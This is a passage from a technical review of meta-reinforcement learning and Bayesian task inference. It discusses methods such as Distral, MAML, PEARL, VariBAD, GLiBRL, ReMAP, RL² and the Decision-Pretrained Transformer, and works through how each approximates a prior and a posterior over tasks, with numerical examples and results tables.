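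Letting the agent assign an environment to a new class therefore works well when its ordinary behaviour reveals that the environment is new, as when a square on its usual route has an unexpected penalty. It gives little protection when only an action the agent avoids would reveal this. By contrast, Brunskill and Li's agent explores thoroughly but can't add a new kind of environment after its first phase.

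### When each task depends on the last

All these results either assume that tasks are drawn independently from a fixed source or consider one task at a time. In many sequences, though, successive tasks are related. Traffic, for instance, is usually heavy in the morning and lighter in the afternoon, so a self-driving car meets the same conditions many times in a row.

When tasks depend on one another, a history of them is less informative than its length suggests. Suppose there are two kinds of task, equally common in the long run, and each task has a 90% chance of being the same kind as the one before. The agent can estimate how common each kind is about as accurately from 90 such tasks as from 10 independent ones. The chance that 13 tasks in a row are all of one kind is 28%, compared with about one in 4,000 if they were independent. An agent that ignores the dependence will be too confident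 in its prior, and it may finish its first phase without having met one of the kinds.

If the agent knows about the dependence, however, it can predict the next task. Suppose each observation is twice as likely under the correct kind of task as under the other, and the agent wants odds of 99 to 1. Starting from even odds, it needs seven observations. If the kind has a 90% chance of staying the same and the agent starts from that prior, it needs four observations when the kind stays the same and ten when it changes, or 4.6 on average.

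*Sequential Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Tirinzoni, Poiani and Restelli, 2020) presents an agent that learns such patterns. It treats the sequence of tasks as a hidden Markov model, in which the kind of task changes with fixed probabilities and the agent observes only the data each task produces. The agent uses this data to estimate a model of each kind of task and the probability that one kind follows another. The agent is given the number of kinds and told when each new task begins.

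In a new task, the agent first drops the kinds that are very unlikely to follow the previous one. It then tests the rest, always choosing the state and action whose result best distinguishes between the remaining candidates. It can stop before it has identified the task, as soon as one policy is nearly optimal under every candidate that is left. Apart from logarithms, the number of tests is at most about

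$$\frac{\min(SA,\, C)}{\max(\Gamma^2, \epsilon^2)\,(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

In Brunskill and Li's bound, exploration always increases as $\epsilon$ gets smaller. Here it stops increasing once $\epsilon$ is below the gap $\Gamma$ between the kinds of task, because the agent reuses a complete policy from an earlier task.

The agent uses its old models only if their errors are below $\epsilon(1-\gamma)/(4(1+\gamma))$, and otherwise it learns from scratch. This prevents negative transfer, but the threshold is strict. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, in an environment where values can reach 10, the errors have to be below 0.007. They shrink only as one over the square root of the number of tasks, so the agent may go through many tasks before it can use its old models. Tirinzoni and colleagues call this wait quite conservative in practice.

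An agent that followed the theorem for dropping unlikely kinds would hardly ever drop any. To guard against dropping the right kind, the theorem sets a very low probability threshold, about one in seven million for 12 kinds, 100 tasks and 95% confidence. The agent also adds a margin for estimation error to each kind's probability before comparing it with the threshold, and this margin would normally be far larger than the threshold. A useful version needs a higher threshold and has to accept some risk of dropping the right kind.

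In simulations, using the order of tasks worked better than ignoring it. In another test, an agent that already had models of the 12 possible layouts had to find a door between two rooms and then a goal. It found the best policy within a few episodes. An agent that started with optimistic values from the earlier tasks took much longer, because it kept running into the wall because of those values.

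These agents could test any action in any state on request. A simulator allows this, but a robot has to travel to each state first. Tirinzoni and colleagues expect the number of steps such an agent needs to grow in proportion to the travel time $D$. Their method also requires every kind of environment to keep coming back, so it doesn't cover a world that drifts towards conditions the agent has never met.

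## How do later multi-task and meta-learning methods learn what tasks have in common?

In the methods of Wilson and colleagues and of Lazaric and Ghavamzadeh, a designer chooses the features of an environment and the formula for how tasks vary. From about 2017, researchers began to replace these choices with neural networks trained on many tasks. This approach, called meta-reinforcement learning, can handle camera images and robot bodies for which nobody could write down a sensible prior. But it is harder to identify the parts of a hierarchical Bayesian model in these networks, such as what serves as the prior, what the agent infers about a new task, and what makes it explore.

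### A shared policy as the prior

Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017), in *Distral*, train agents on several tasks at the same time. Each task $i$ has its own policy $\pi_i$, and a shared policy $\pi_0$ connects them. Training maximises

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big( R_i(s_t,a_t) - c_{KL} \log\frac{\pi_i(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)} - c_{Ent} \log \pi_i(a_t \mid s_t) \Big)\Big].$$

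The first term is the task's reward. The second penalises a task policy for departing from the shared one, and the third rewards it for staying random, so that it keeps exploring. For a fixed $\pi_0$, the best task policy is

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a \mid s)^{\alpha}\, e^{\beta Q_i(s,a)}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{c_{KL}}{c_{KL}+c_{Ent}}, \quad \beta = \frac{1}{c_{KL}+c_{Ent}},$$

where $Q_i$ is the value of an action with the penalty and the bonus included. This has the form of Bayes' rule. The shared policy is the prior, the task policy is the posterior, and the exponential of the value stands in for the likelihood. Suppose the shared policy goes left 90% of the time, but in this task going right is worth one point more. With $\beta = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the task policy goes right 45% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.5$, which weakens the prior, it goes right 71% of the time.

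The shared policy in turn imitates the average behaviour of the task policies. Where all the task policies choose the same action, it gives that action a probability near one, and where they differ, it spreads its probability across actions. It therefore captures how much tasks vary, but only in which actions to take. Teh and colleagues note that this resembles hierarchical Bayes, which would average parameters instead. They argue that averaging policies makes more sense because the individual weights of a neural network usually mean nothing by themselves.

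The shared policy differs from a Bayesian prior mainly in that its influence doesn't fade as data accumulates. A prior worth 15 observations hardly matters after 1,000, but the penalty coefficient $c_{KL}$ stays constant throughout training. Teh and colleagues suggest that later work could adjust the KL and entropy coefficients during learning.

The shared policy also affects how the agent explores. In one experiment, two rooms were joined by a corridor and the goal was in a different place in each task. The agent could see its previous action, and the shared policy learned to keep going in the same direction along the corridor, whereas an agent without this habit wanders back and forth. The random bonus guards against the task policies settling on one solution too early. This can happen if the agent solves an easy task first, because the shared policy may copy that solution and the other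 task policies may then adopt it before they find any reward themselves.

Distral was tested on three sets of first-person 3D tasks. On eight mazes, it learned faster and reached higher final scores than separate agents, a single agent for all the tasks, and agents that shared part of a network. On eight laser-tag games, which differed much more from each other, it did clearly better than the single agent but not significantly better than separate ones. Training took up to 400 million steps per maze, so the results are evidence about sharing during very long training and don't show whether an agent could learn a new maze in 100 steps.

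Distral's penalty becomes infinite if a task policy takes an action that the shared policy never takes, so the shared policy must give some probability to every action that any task needs. *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization* (2023) builds on Distral but bases the penalty on how far probability has to move to turn one policy into another. This penalty can stay finite in such cases.

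### A shared starting point

Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, in 2017. Here the tasks share only the initial weights $\phi$ of a network. In task $k$, the learner takes one or a few gradient steps on a small batch of data:

$$\theta_k = \phi - \eta\, \nabla L_k^{\text{first}}(\phi).$$

Training then adjusts $\phi$ to minimize the loss $L_k^{\text{new}}(\theta_k)$ on further data from the same tasks. The aim is to find a starting point from which a few steps are enough.

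Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, argue that $\phi$ is an approximate empirical-Bayes prior. In a hierarchical model, the best single $\phi$ maximizes the probability of the data from all tasks, after averaging over the possible $\theta_k$. That average is intractable for a neural network, but a single good estimate of $\theta_k$ could replace it. Gradient descent that stops early provides such an estimate, because it fits the data while staying near $\phi$. For linear regression with squared error, a fixed number of gradient descent steps from $\phi$ gives exactly the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centred on $\phi$.

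The red squares show that a fixed number of gradient steps acts like a prior whose weight grows with the number of observations. Let $\phi = -1.9$, and let each gradient step move the estimate 10% of the way to the average observed reward. Five steps move it 41% of the way. With ten observations, a Bayesian agent would move equally far if its prior were worth 14 observations, close to the 15 inferred from the earlier mazes. With 100 observations, five steps still move the estimate only 41% of the way, which is equivalent to using a prior worth 144 observations. A Bayesian agent with a prior worth 15 would move 87% of the way, and gradient descent would need about 19 steps to match it.

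The starting point is learned from the tasks, but the strength of the prior depends on the step size, the number of steps and the amount of data, so it isn't an estimate of how much tasks vary. Grant and colleagues point out that one could also learn a matrix of step sizes, which would put some information about the tasks into the prior's covariance.

The argument gets weaker outside linear regression. In a deep network, the weights after a few steps may not be the most probable ones under any prior we could write down in advance. A single estimate is also a poor substitute for an average unless the posterior is sharply peaked. Grant and colleagues tried replacing the single estimate with a Gaussian approximation. On a standard test of recognising images from one example per class, accuracy rose from 48.7% to 49.4%, which is little evidence of a benefit given a margin of error of about 1.8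 points. Training took nine hours instead of five.

Their derivation also assumes that the loss is a negative log-probability, as in supervised learning. In reinforcement learning the loss is the negative of the reward, so the result isn't a posterior in the usual sense. Li and colleagues' policies have the same problem, because they use an estimated reward in place of a likelihood. I therefore think the Bayesian reading explains well why MAML works, but doesn't justify trusting MAML to measure uncertainty. MAML also has no separate exploration rule. The initial policy collects the data for the first gradient step, so it must gather useful information about the task as well as be a good starting point for learning.

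### Amortised inference

Gibbs sampling and the other inference methods described so far start a new calculation for each task. Amortised inference instead trains a network to output an approximate posterior. Training takes a lot of computation, but every later task reuses the same network, so inference for each one takes only a single pass through it.

Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, used this idea in an algorithm called PEARL. A short vector $z$ represents the task, and the policy takes both the state and $z$ as inputs. The inference network, or encoder, reads each transition $c_n$ separately and outputs a Gaussian with mean $\mu_n$ and variance $v_n$. Multiplying these Gaussians gives the task posterior. For each component of $z$,

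$$\frac{1}{v} = \sum_n \frac{1}{v_n}, \qquad \mu = v \sum_n \frac{\mu_n}{v_n}.$$

This is the weighted average from the red-square example, except that the network has learned how much weight to give each transition. The order of the transitions doesn't affect the result, which is appropriate for an MDP.

The encoder is trained to minimise

$$\text{critic loss} + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid c_{1:N})\,\|\,\mathcal N(0, I)\big).$$

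The critic network estimates the value of actions, so the first term makes $z$ encode the information needed to predict values in this task. The second term penalises the posterior $q$ for differing from a standard Gaussian, which discourages the encoder from storing details that don't help.

The prior over $z$ is the same standard Gaussian whatever the tasks, and the agent learns what the values of $z$ mean. If four fifths of the training tasks reward running forwards, then roughly four fifths of the Gaussian's probability should come to represent running forwards. The learned prior is therefore in the weights of the networks. Since training finds only one set of weights, this is a plug-in estimate, like the prior that treated the average of four mazes as certain. Treating the estimate as certain does little harm after thousands of training tasks but could do a lot after four.

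PEARL explores by posterior sampling, keeping each draw of $z$ for a whole episode. Its policy can also learn from old data, which most earlier meta-reinforcement learning methods couldn't use. On six simulated robot problems, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training experience than those methods.

*Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati) points out a flaw in the rule for combining transitions. By Bayes' rule, the Gaussians for all the transitions must together count the prior exactly once, so the correct Gaussian for each transition depends on how many there are. Suppose the prior is $N(0,1)$, the noise variance is 1, and ten observations average 2. The correct posterior has mean 1.82 and variance 0.09. If the encoder has learned the correct posterior for a single observation, multiplying ten of these posteriors counts the prior ten times and gives a mean of 1 and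 a variance of 0.05. If it has learned to leave the prior out, the result for ten observations is nearly correct (mean 2, variance 0.1), but a single observation of 2 gives a mean of 2 instead of 1. A well-trained encoder can therefore be nearly correct when it has plenty of data, and the flaw matters most in the first few steps of a task, when a prior is most useful.

### A policy that takes the belief as input

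PEARL's agent never takes an action just to gain information, which is the usual weakness of posterior sampling. In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) aim for the Bayes-optimal policy instead. A recurrent encoder, a network with a memory, reads the history $\tau_{:t}$ up to step $t$ and outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian belief $q(m \mid \tau_{:t})$ over a vector $m$ that represents the task. The policy receives this whole belief along with the state, so it can act differently when the agent is unsure.

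Ideally, the model would give the states and rewards in a complete run $\tau_{:H}$ the highest possible probability, averaged over all values of $m$. That average is intractable, so training maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

$$\log p(\tau_{:H}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(m \mid \tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau_{:H} \mid m)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(m \mid \tau_{:t})\,\|\,p(m)\big).$$

The left side is the quantity that a hierarchical Bayesian model uses to judge a value of $\phi$, namely the probability that it gave to a task's data. (The actions are taken as given.) The first term on the right measures how well a second network, the decoder, predicts the run when $m$ comes from the agent's belief at step $t$. It is a sum over single steps:

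$$\log p(\tau_{:H} \mid m) = \log p(s_0 \mid m) + \sum_i \big[\log p(s_{i+1} \mid s_i,a_i,m) + \log p(r_{i+1} \mid s_i,a_i,s_{i+1},m)\big].$$

The sum can cover steps both before and after $t$ because training takes place after the run is over. Including the later steps trains the encoder to infer from the history what the places the agent hasn't visited are like. The last term in the bound keeps the belief close to a prior $p(m)$. The prior is a standard Gaussian at the first step and the previous step's belief after that, so the belief should change only as much as the new observation justifies.

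The full objective is the sum of these bounds over every $t$ plus the expected reward over the whole period in which the agent is learning. Because that reward includes the early steps, the policy learns to explore when doing so increases later reward. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues train the policy separately from the other two networks. In a new task, the agent needs no decoder, gradient steps or planning.

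Because the decoder predicts the future, the belief that maximises the bound isn't exactly the Bayesian one. Suppose the history leaves a 60% chance that the task is of kind A and a 40% chance that it is of kind B, and the rest of the run would be 1,000 times more likely under the true kind than under the other. If the decoder describes both kinds correctly, the bound is highest when $q$ gives A a probability of 86% rather than 60%. The networks can get around this, for example by using some values of $m$ to mean "probably A, but possibly B". The policy can work well with such a code, but we shouldn't read the spread of $q$ as a calibrated measure of uncertainty.

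Zintgraf and colleagues compared exploration rules in a small grid with a hidden goal, where they could compute the Bayes-optimal policy. Each episode lasted 15 steps. From its second episode on, the Bayes-optimal agent performed as well as an agent that knew the goal. VariBAD reached that level in its third episode, and posterior sampling needed six. Posterior sampling was slower even though it had the exact posterior and VariBAD had only an approximate one. It takes the shortest path to one guessed goal after another and often crosses the same cells again, while VariBAD searches the area systematically.

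VariBAD also earned more reward during learning than existing methods on simulated robots, though nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal score for those tasks. How well it explores depends on its training, so a policy trained to do well over six episodes may explore too much or too little when given a different number.

### From 2019 to 2026

These four methods are no longer current, but researchers still use them as baselines. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) trace the development from MAML and an early recurrent agent, RL², to DeepMind's large Adaptive Agent. Most of the agents they cover after MAML have no explicit posterior and instead learn to respond to their own history. Hoppmann and Scholz add that large general models increasingly show abilities that once required special training.

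Other methods keep an explicit task variable but give it a more flexible prior. CEMRL uses a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians, and MELTS uses a Dirichlet process mixture. Two recent methods restore more of the structure of the older Bayesian models.

### Exact updates on learned features

You and Kurniawati object to the approximations in PEARL and VariBAD. An amortised posterior can be worse than the best Gaussian for the data at hand, and in bad cases the encoder ignores the data and returns the prior. Their method, GLiBRL, avoids both problems by using a network only for the features. The task's own parameters $w$ enter linearly:

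$$r = c(s,a,s')^{\top} w + \text{noise}.$$

The next state has a model of the same form. All tasks share the features $c$, while $w$ and the noise variance are unknown in each new task. If $C$ is a matrix with one row of features for each of $N$ transitions, the exact update for the rewards is

$$\Xi' = \Xi + C^{\top} C, \qquad M' = \Xi'^{-1}\big(\Xi M + C^{\top} r\big),$$

$$\nu' = \nu + N, \qquad \Omega' = \Omega + r^{\top} r + M^{\top} \Xi M - M'^{\top} \Xi' M'.$$

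$M$ is the estimate of the weights, and $\Xi$ measures how many observations it is worth. Together, $\nu$ and $\Omega$ give an estimate of the noise variance, roughly $\Omega/\nu$, and how many observations that estimate is worth. With a single feature that always equals 1, the update for $M$ is the same as the red-square calculation, where the plug-in prior had $M = -1.9$ and $\Xi = 15$.

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris also used weighted sums of shared functions. The new part is how GLiBRL learns the features. Because the update is exact, the probability of each task's data has an exact formula too, and gradient ascent can maximise it directly instead of a bound. For the rewards it is

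$$\log p(\text{data}) = -\tfrac12 \sum_k \Big( \log|\Xi'_k| + \nu'_k \log\big|\tfrac12 \Omega'_k\big| \Big) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term penalises features so flexible that they could fit almost anything, and the second penalises the errors that remain. The prior on $w$ stays fixed, with a mean of zero. But doubling a feature has the same effect as quadrupling the prior variance of its weight, so the features can still encode how much tasks vary. As in PEARL, the learned prior is a single estimate, here of the network that produces the features.

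The posterior over $w$ and the noise is exact, given those features, but that doesn't make the agent's behaviour Bayes-optimal. The policy receives only the posterior means, because training became unstable when You and Kurniawati included the covariances. They also scale the means to a standard length. If an estimate starts at zero and grows with the evidence, its length carries some information about how much the agent knows, and the scaling removes most of it. VariBAD's posterior is less accurate, but its policy receives information about the agent's uncertainty, which a Bayes-optimal policy needs.

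The experiments compared GLiBRL with eight other methods, four of them on locomotion tasks in the simulator MuJoCo, where a robot has to find out from its rewards which way or how fast to run. With a tenth of the training steps, GLiBRL matched or beat RL², VariBAD and a transformer called TrMRL, by up to a factor of 1.5. It probably needed fewer steps largely because its underlying algorithm can reuse old data, which those three can't easily do. PEARL is the fairer comparison because it used the same algorithm and the same number of steps, and GLiBRL's return was up to 1.8 times as high. But the two also explore differently, and the tests measured performance without any practice in the new task, which doesn't suit PEARL because it spends whole episodes acting on guesses about the task.

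One comparison tested GLiBRL against seven other methods on MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks. All the methods trained on 10 or 45 kinds of task and were then tested on five new kinds. GLiBRL had the highest overall success rate in both cases. The table gives the average rank during training (1 is best) for the methods with results on each task.

| Method | How it adapts | 10 training tasks | 45 training tasks |
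|---|---|---|---|
| GLiBRL | Exact posterior on learned features | 2.50 | 2.32 |
| MAML | Gradient steps from a learned start | 2.25 | 2.48 |
| ECET | Network that reads the history | 2.54 | 2.72 |
| RL² | Network that reads the history | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| TrMRL | Network that reads the history | 3.32 | 3.72 |
| AMAGO | Network that reads the history | 3.51 | 3.83 |
| VariBAD | Amortised posterior | 3.94 | 3.83 |

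GLiBRL therefore does not lead consistently, and a method from 2017 has a better average rank with 10 training tasks. There are only five test tasks, so a single task can change the average a lot. GLiBRL usually ranked first or second at closing a door, but its average rank on a sweeping task was only 4.4.

The gap between GLiBRL and VariBAD is better evidence for exact inference, since both give the policy an inferred description of the task. But GLiBRL had a low success rate when that description was the raw posterior means, and most of the improvement came from scaling them to a standard length. So I wouldn't credit the whole gap to the exact update.

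### A Dirichlet process in the space of tasks

A single Gaussian prior causes trouble when there are distinct kinds of task. If some tasks reward running forwards and others running backwards, the values of $z$ halfway between them may stand for something useless, such as standing still. Meng, Wang and colleagues, in *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, replace the Gaussian with a Dirichlet process mixture. In their method, ReMAP, an encoder turns the last 48 steps into a Gaussian over $z$, and a decoder predicts the next state, the reward and the kind of task. Training alternates between two steps:

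1. Keep the mixture fixed and train the encoder and decoder. A penalty pulls each posterior towards the mixture's components, in proportion to how well each component explains it.
2. Keep the encoder fixed and fit the mixture to recent values of $z$. The program can add a component for points that fit badly, or merge two components if that improves the fit.

The components serve the same purpose as Wilson and colleagues' classes, but the 2007 model treats each maze as one data point, while ReMAP treats each 48-step window as one. A single task can supply thousands of windows, so the size of a component reflects how much data the agent collected, not how many tasks were of that kind. The decoder also learns from the correct task labels, so ReMAP doesn't have to discover the kinds of task from experience alone.

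The other half of the method, which does not involve the prior, learns task inference on a very simple body, essentially a sliding mass with friction. A high-level policy, learned on the same body, issues commands such as a target speed. Each real robot body has its own controller, which learns separately to follow these commands, so the same inference network and high-level policy work for all the bodies. The robot acts on its current estimate of the task, without a special exploration rule, and sometimes overshoots at first because it has too little history to estimate the task well.

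Meng and colleagues tested ReMAP on four kinds of task: reaching a position ahead or behind, and running forwards or backwards at a given speed. The table shows the squared tracking error for a simulated cheetah, both averaged over the run and at the last step.

| Method | Prior on tasks | Position, average | Position, last step | Speed, average | Speed, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | None explicit | 41.35 | 40.28 | 4.26 | 3.59 |
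| PEARL | One Gaussian | 52.21 | 74.91 | 4.55 | 3.73 |
| CEMRL | Fixed number of Gaussians | 19.68 | 8.15 | 0.32 | 0.190 |
| MELTS | Dirichlet process mixture | 20.24 | 2.79 | 0.32 | 0.301 |
| ReMAP | Dirichlet process mixture, separate control | 2.16 | 0.005 | 0.34 | 0.157 |

Meng and colleagues report that ReMAP reduces last-step error by 94.75% to 99.79%. Those figures combine position and speed errors, and the much larger position errors dominate. For speed alone, ReMAP's last-step error is 17% below CEMRL's, and its average error is slightly higher than those of CEMRL and MELTS.

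The comparison with MELTS is the most informative because both methods use a Dirichlet process mixture, so the drop in average position error from 20.24 to 2.16 must come mostly from something else. The obvious candidate is that ReMAP separates task inference from robot control, while MELTS has to learn what the task is while it is still learning to run. ReMAP may also have an advantage because its formula for commands uses the size of the target as an input. If this is the true target, the other methods have to infer something that ReMAP is given.

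The stronger evidence for a mixture is the large gap, in both position and speed, between PEARL and the two older mixture methods. The methods also differ in other ways, but the gap is consistent with the argument about distinct kinds of task. Leaving the number of components open made less difference. CEMRL and MELTS had nearly the same average errors, and each did better on one of the two last-step measures.

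The separation also let ReMAP learn task inference once instead of four times, so it needed about 38 million steps of experience for four robot bodies, 23.8% of the 160 million that MELTS needed. The reduction would presumably be smaller with only one body. Although a Dirichlet process always allows for a new class, ReMAP freezes its inference network before deployment, and all four kinds of task in the tests had appeared in training.

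## Do networks that adapt from their own history infer the task as a Bayesian would?

VariBAD and PEARL each have a component that represents the agent's belief about the task. A network with a memory can adapt without one, by reading everything that has happened since the task began while its weights stay fixed. This is called in-context reinforcement learning. Ideal training would make such a network act as if it had a prior and updated it correctly, even though nobody specifies a prior or programs the network to apply Bayes' rule. It is harder to say how close trained networks come to that ideal.

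### Learning inside a network's memory

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on a long series of tasks. At every step the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It keeps its memory between episodes of a task and loses it when a new task begins. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to maximise the total reward over all the episodes of a task. An action that brings no reward in the first episode can therefore still increase the total if it reveals something useful for the second.

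In RL², memory replaces the belief of an agent in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and the training tasks replace the agent's prior.

Duan and colleagues compared RL² with methods that received the true task distribution as their prior. In the bandits, each action had a success probability between 0 and 1. The random MDPs had ten states, five actions and ten steps per episode. The Gittins index gives the Bayes-optimal policy for a bandit that continues forever with discounted rewards. The table shows the average total reward.

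| Problem | Episodes | RL² | Posterior sampling | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, 50 actions | 10 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Bandit, 50 actions | 500 | 438.9 | 427.2 | 463.7 |
| Bandit, 5 actions | 500 | 401.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 |
| Random MDP | 10 | 156.2 | 138.1 | |
| Random MDP | 100 | 1,913.7 | 1,939.5 | |

With 50 actions and ten tries, posterior sampling hardly beats random choice, which scored 5.1. The highest of the 49 success rates it samples for untried actions averages 0.98, so one of them nearly always exceeds the rate sampled for an action that has just succeeded. RL² learned to stop exploring sooner. It also beat the Gittins index, which is possible because the index is optimal for an endless bandit but not for one with ten tries.

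The random MDPs show the same pattern. Each has 500 unknown numbers (50 mean rewards and 450 free transition probabilities), and ten episodes provide only 100 steps. Duan and colleagues suggest that RL² does well with so few steps because it settles on a reasonable policy early. With 100 episodes, posterior sampling is about 1% ahead.

The largest shortfall was on the bandit with 50 actions and 500 tries. To find the cause, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins strategy, and it then performed as well as that strategy. The network could therefore carry out the Gittins strategy but had not learned it through reinforcement learning.

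### Why training can produce Bayes' rule

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why a network might learn Bayesian inference without being told to. In the earlier gold example, 80% of dark-rock squares hold gold at half of all sites, and 5% do at the other half. If a network trains on 1,000 sites to predict the second dig from the first, the first dig finds gold at about 425 of them, of which 400 are rich and 25 are poor. At those 425 sites, the second dig finds gold 76% of the time, as Bayes' rule predicts. After a first dig that finds nothing, the figure is 18%.

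The network doesn't need to know which sites are rich, or even that there are two kinds. It only has to match the frequencies in its training data, and these already reflect the posterior. In general, if training draws a task $\theta$ from $P(\theta)$ and the network sees only the history $h$, the next observation $x$ has probability

$$P(x \mid h) = \sum_\theta P(x \mid \theta, h)\, P(\theta \mid h).$$

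When tasks are drawn from a prior, the next outcome given the history follows the Bayesian posterior predictive distribution, which averages the possible tasks' predictions, weighted by each task's posterior probability. A network penalised by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each outcome does best by predicting this distribution. BAMCP relies on the same property of sampled tasks to avoid updating its belief inside the search tree.

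Ortega and colleagues describe two ways to train a network to act, which lead to different behaviour. A network trained to predict the action of an expert who knows the task outputs the probability that each action is the best one, so sampling from its output is posterior sampling. A network trained to maximise reward over the whole task, as in RL², ideally learns the Bayes-optimal policy. In the maze with the door, an ideal network trained to predict the expert would therefore earn 1.3 points less over ten episodes than an ideal network trained to maximise reward.

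By the same argument, the network's memory needs to contain only a sufficient statistic, a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to the task. After 20 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, there are over a million possible histories but only 21 possible counts of heads. Training doesn't force the memory to be this compact, however. When a task allows no compact summary, the number of histories the network must tell apart grows exponentially with their length.

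All this assumes that training finds the best possible network, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". The assumption clearly failed for RL² on the hardest bandit. Even a well-trained network may behave differently on histories unlike those in its training data, especially longer ones.

### Looking inside trained networks

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the prediction on 14 small problems with known Bayes-optimal solutions. They trained ten networks on each problem, with 20 steps per episode. In ten of the problems, a recurrent network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as a coin toss or a draw from a Gaussian with an unknown mean. The other four were bandits with two actions.

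The trained networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones, and in the bandits the networks earned nearly the same reward as the Bayesian agents. The ten networks for each problem differed early in training and then converged on the same behaviour. This supports the theory well, at least for two-action bandits with up to 100 million training steps.

Similar behaviour could still come from different calculations, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memories with the Bayesian agent's counts. They trained a second network to translate one agent's internal state into the other's, put the translated state into the other agent, and checked whether that agent's output was right. This worked very well when they translated the network's memory into Bayesian counts, but translating in the other direction sometimes gave the wrong output.

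Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than the task requires. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave a Bayesian agent in the same state, but a recurrent network may store them differently. The method may also have caused some of the failures, because it translated the counts into only the few dimensions that explain most of the variation in the network's memory and set the rest to their averages.

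The successful translation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the memories of untrained networks were also easy to translate. A large random network tends to give every history its own internal state, and a flexible translator can compute the right counts from that state. Whether the outputs are correct after translation is a better test, and the trained networks did well on it.

Nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal policy for larger problems, so researchers need something else to compare agents with. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares DeepMind's Adaptive Agent with human players on 30 hand-designed tasks that weren't in its training set. Both improved with repeated attempts, and on most tasks the agent's scores rose at least as steeply as the players', particularly over the first few attempts. Hoppmann and Scholz discuss techniques that helped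 this agent scale, such as an automated curriculum of training tasks. The comparison with human players shows that learning from history works on problems much more complex than bandits, but not whether the agent's inferences were Bayesian, since an agent can adapt as fast as a person without being close to optimal.

### Imitating a learner or predicting the best action

RL² has to learn to explore well by trial and error. Two later methods avoid this by training a transformer to predict actions in recorded data.

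*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) trains a transformer on the histories of agents that each learned a single task from scratch. The transformer reads many episodes of a history and predicts the agent's next action. Because the agent was improving, an accurate prediction has to be slightly better than the behaviour in the history so far. In a new task, the transformer reads its own history, and its policy improves without any change to its weights. It also learns from less data than the algorithm it was trained to imitate.

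Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train on the answer instead of the learning process. For each training example of their Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT, they do the following:

1. Draw a task and collect a dataset $D$ of steps in it, for example by acting at random.
2. Pick a state $s$ and look up the best action $a^*$ for it.
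3. Train the transformer $M$ to predict $a^*$ from $s$ and the first $j$ steps of $D$, for every $j$, by minimising $-\log M(a^* \mid s, D_j)$.

In a new task, the transformer starts with an empty dataset, samples each action from its prediction and adds the results to the dataset. It explores because its predictions are uncertain at first, although nothing in its training rewards exploration.

Because the labels are correct whatever policy collected the data, DPT can learn to behave better than that policy. Lee and colleagues showed this with bandits in which each action's average reward was a weighted sum of a few features. They collected the data with a version of Thompson sampling that ignored the features. The transformer wasn't given the features either, but it did almost as well as an algorithm that was, and much better than the one that collected its data.

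Lee and colleagues also tested DPT in a dark room of 10 by 10 squares with a hidden goal. They trained it on 80 goal positions and tested it on the other 20. Given a dataset of random wandering that averaged a reward of 1.1 per episode, DPT earned 61.5. When it had to explore for itself, it found the goals faster than Algorithm Distillation and finished with more reward than RL². The comparison with RL² somewhat favours DPT, because DPT had 40 episodes to adapt and RL² had only the four it was trained for.

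The drawback is that someone must know the best actions in the training tasks, although labels from an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning worked nearly as well in the dark room. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces rewards with comparisons between two actions or two runs, both in training and in new tasks. One of its methods still needs the best actions as labels, while others learn from the comparisons alone.

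### When prediction becomes posterior sampling

Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, DPT behaves exactly like posterior sampling with the training distribution as its prior. Most of the proof repeats Ortega and colleagues' argument. The best prediction of $a^*$ gives each action its posterior probability of being the best one, and posterior sampling chooses actions with those same probabilities.

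The theorem assumes that the transformer has learned these probabilities perfectly for every possible dataset. This would require unlimited training data and a large enough network.

The actions in the training data must also depend only on what the policy that collected them had observed. If an expert who knew the task collected the data, the expert's choices would be clues to the task, and the transformer would learn that frequent actions tend to be good ones. When Lee and colleagues mixed expert data into the training sets, the transformer became more cautious about rarely tried actions. Without such clues, it doesn't matter which policy collected the data, as long as the policies being compared could have produced the same datasets. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats DPT as a special case of imitating an expert on tasks drawn from a prior, and likewise finds that the ideal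 DPT policy doesn't depend on the algorithm that collected the data.

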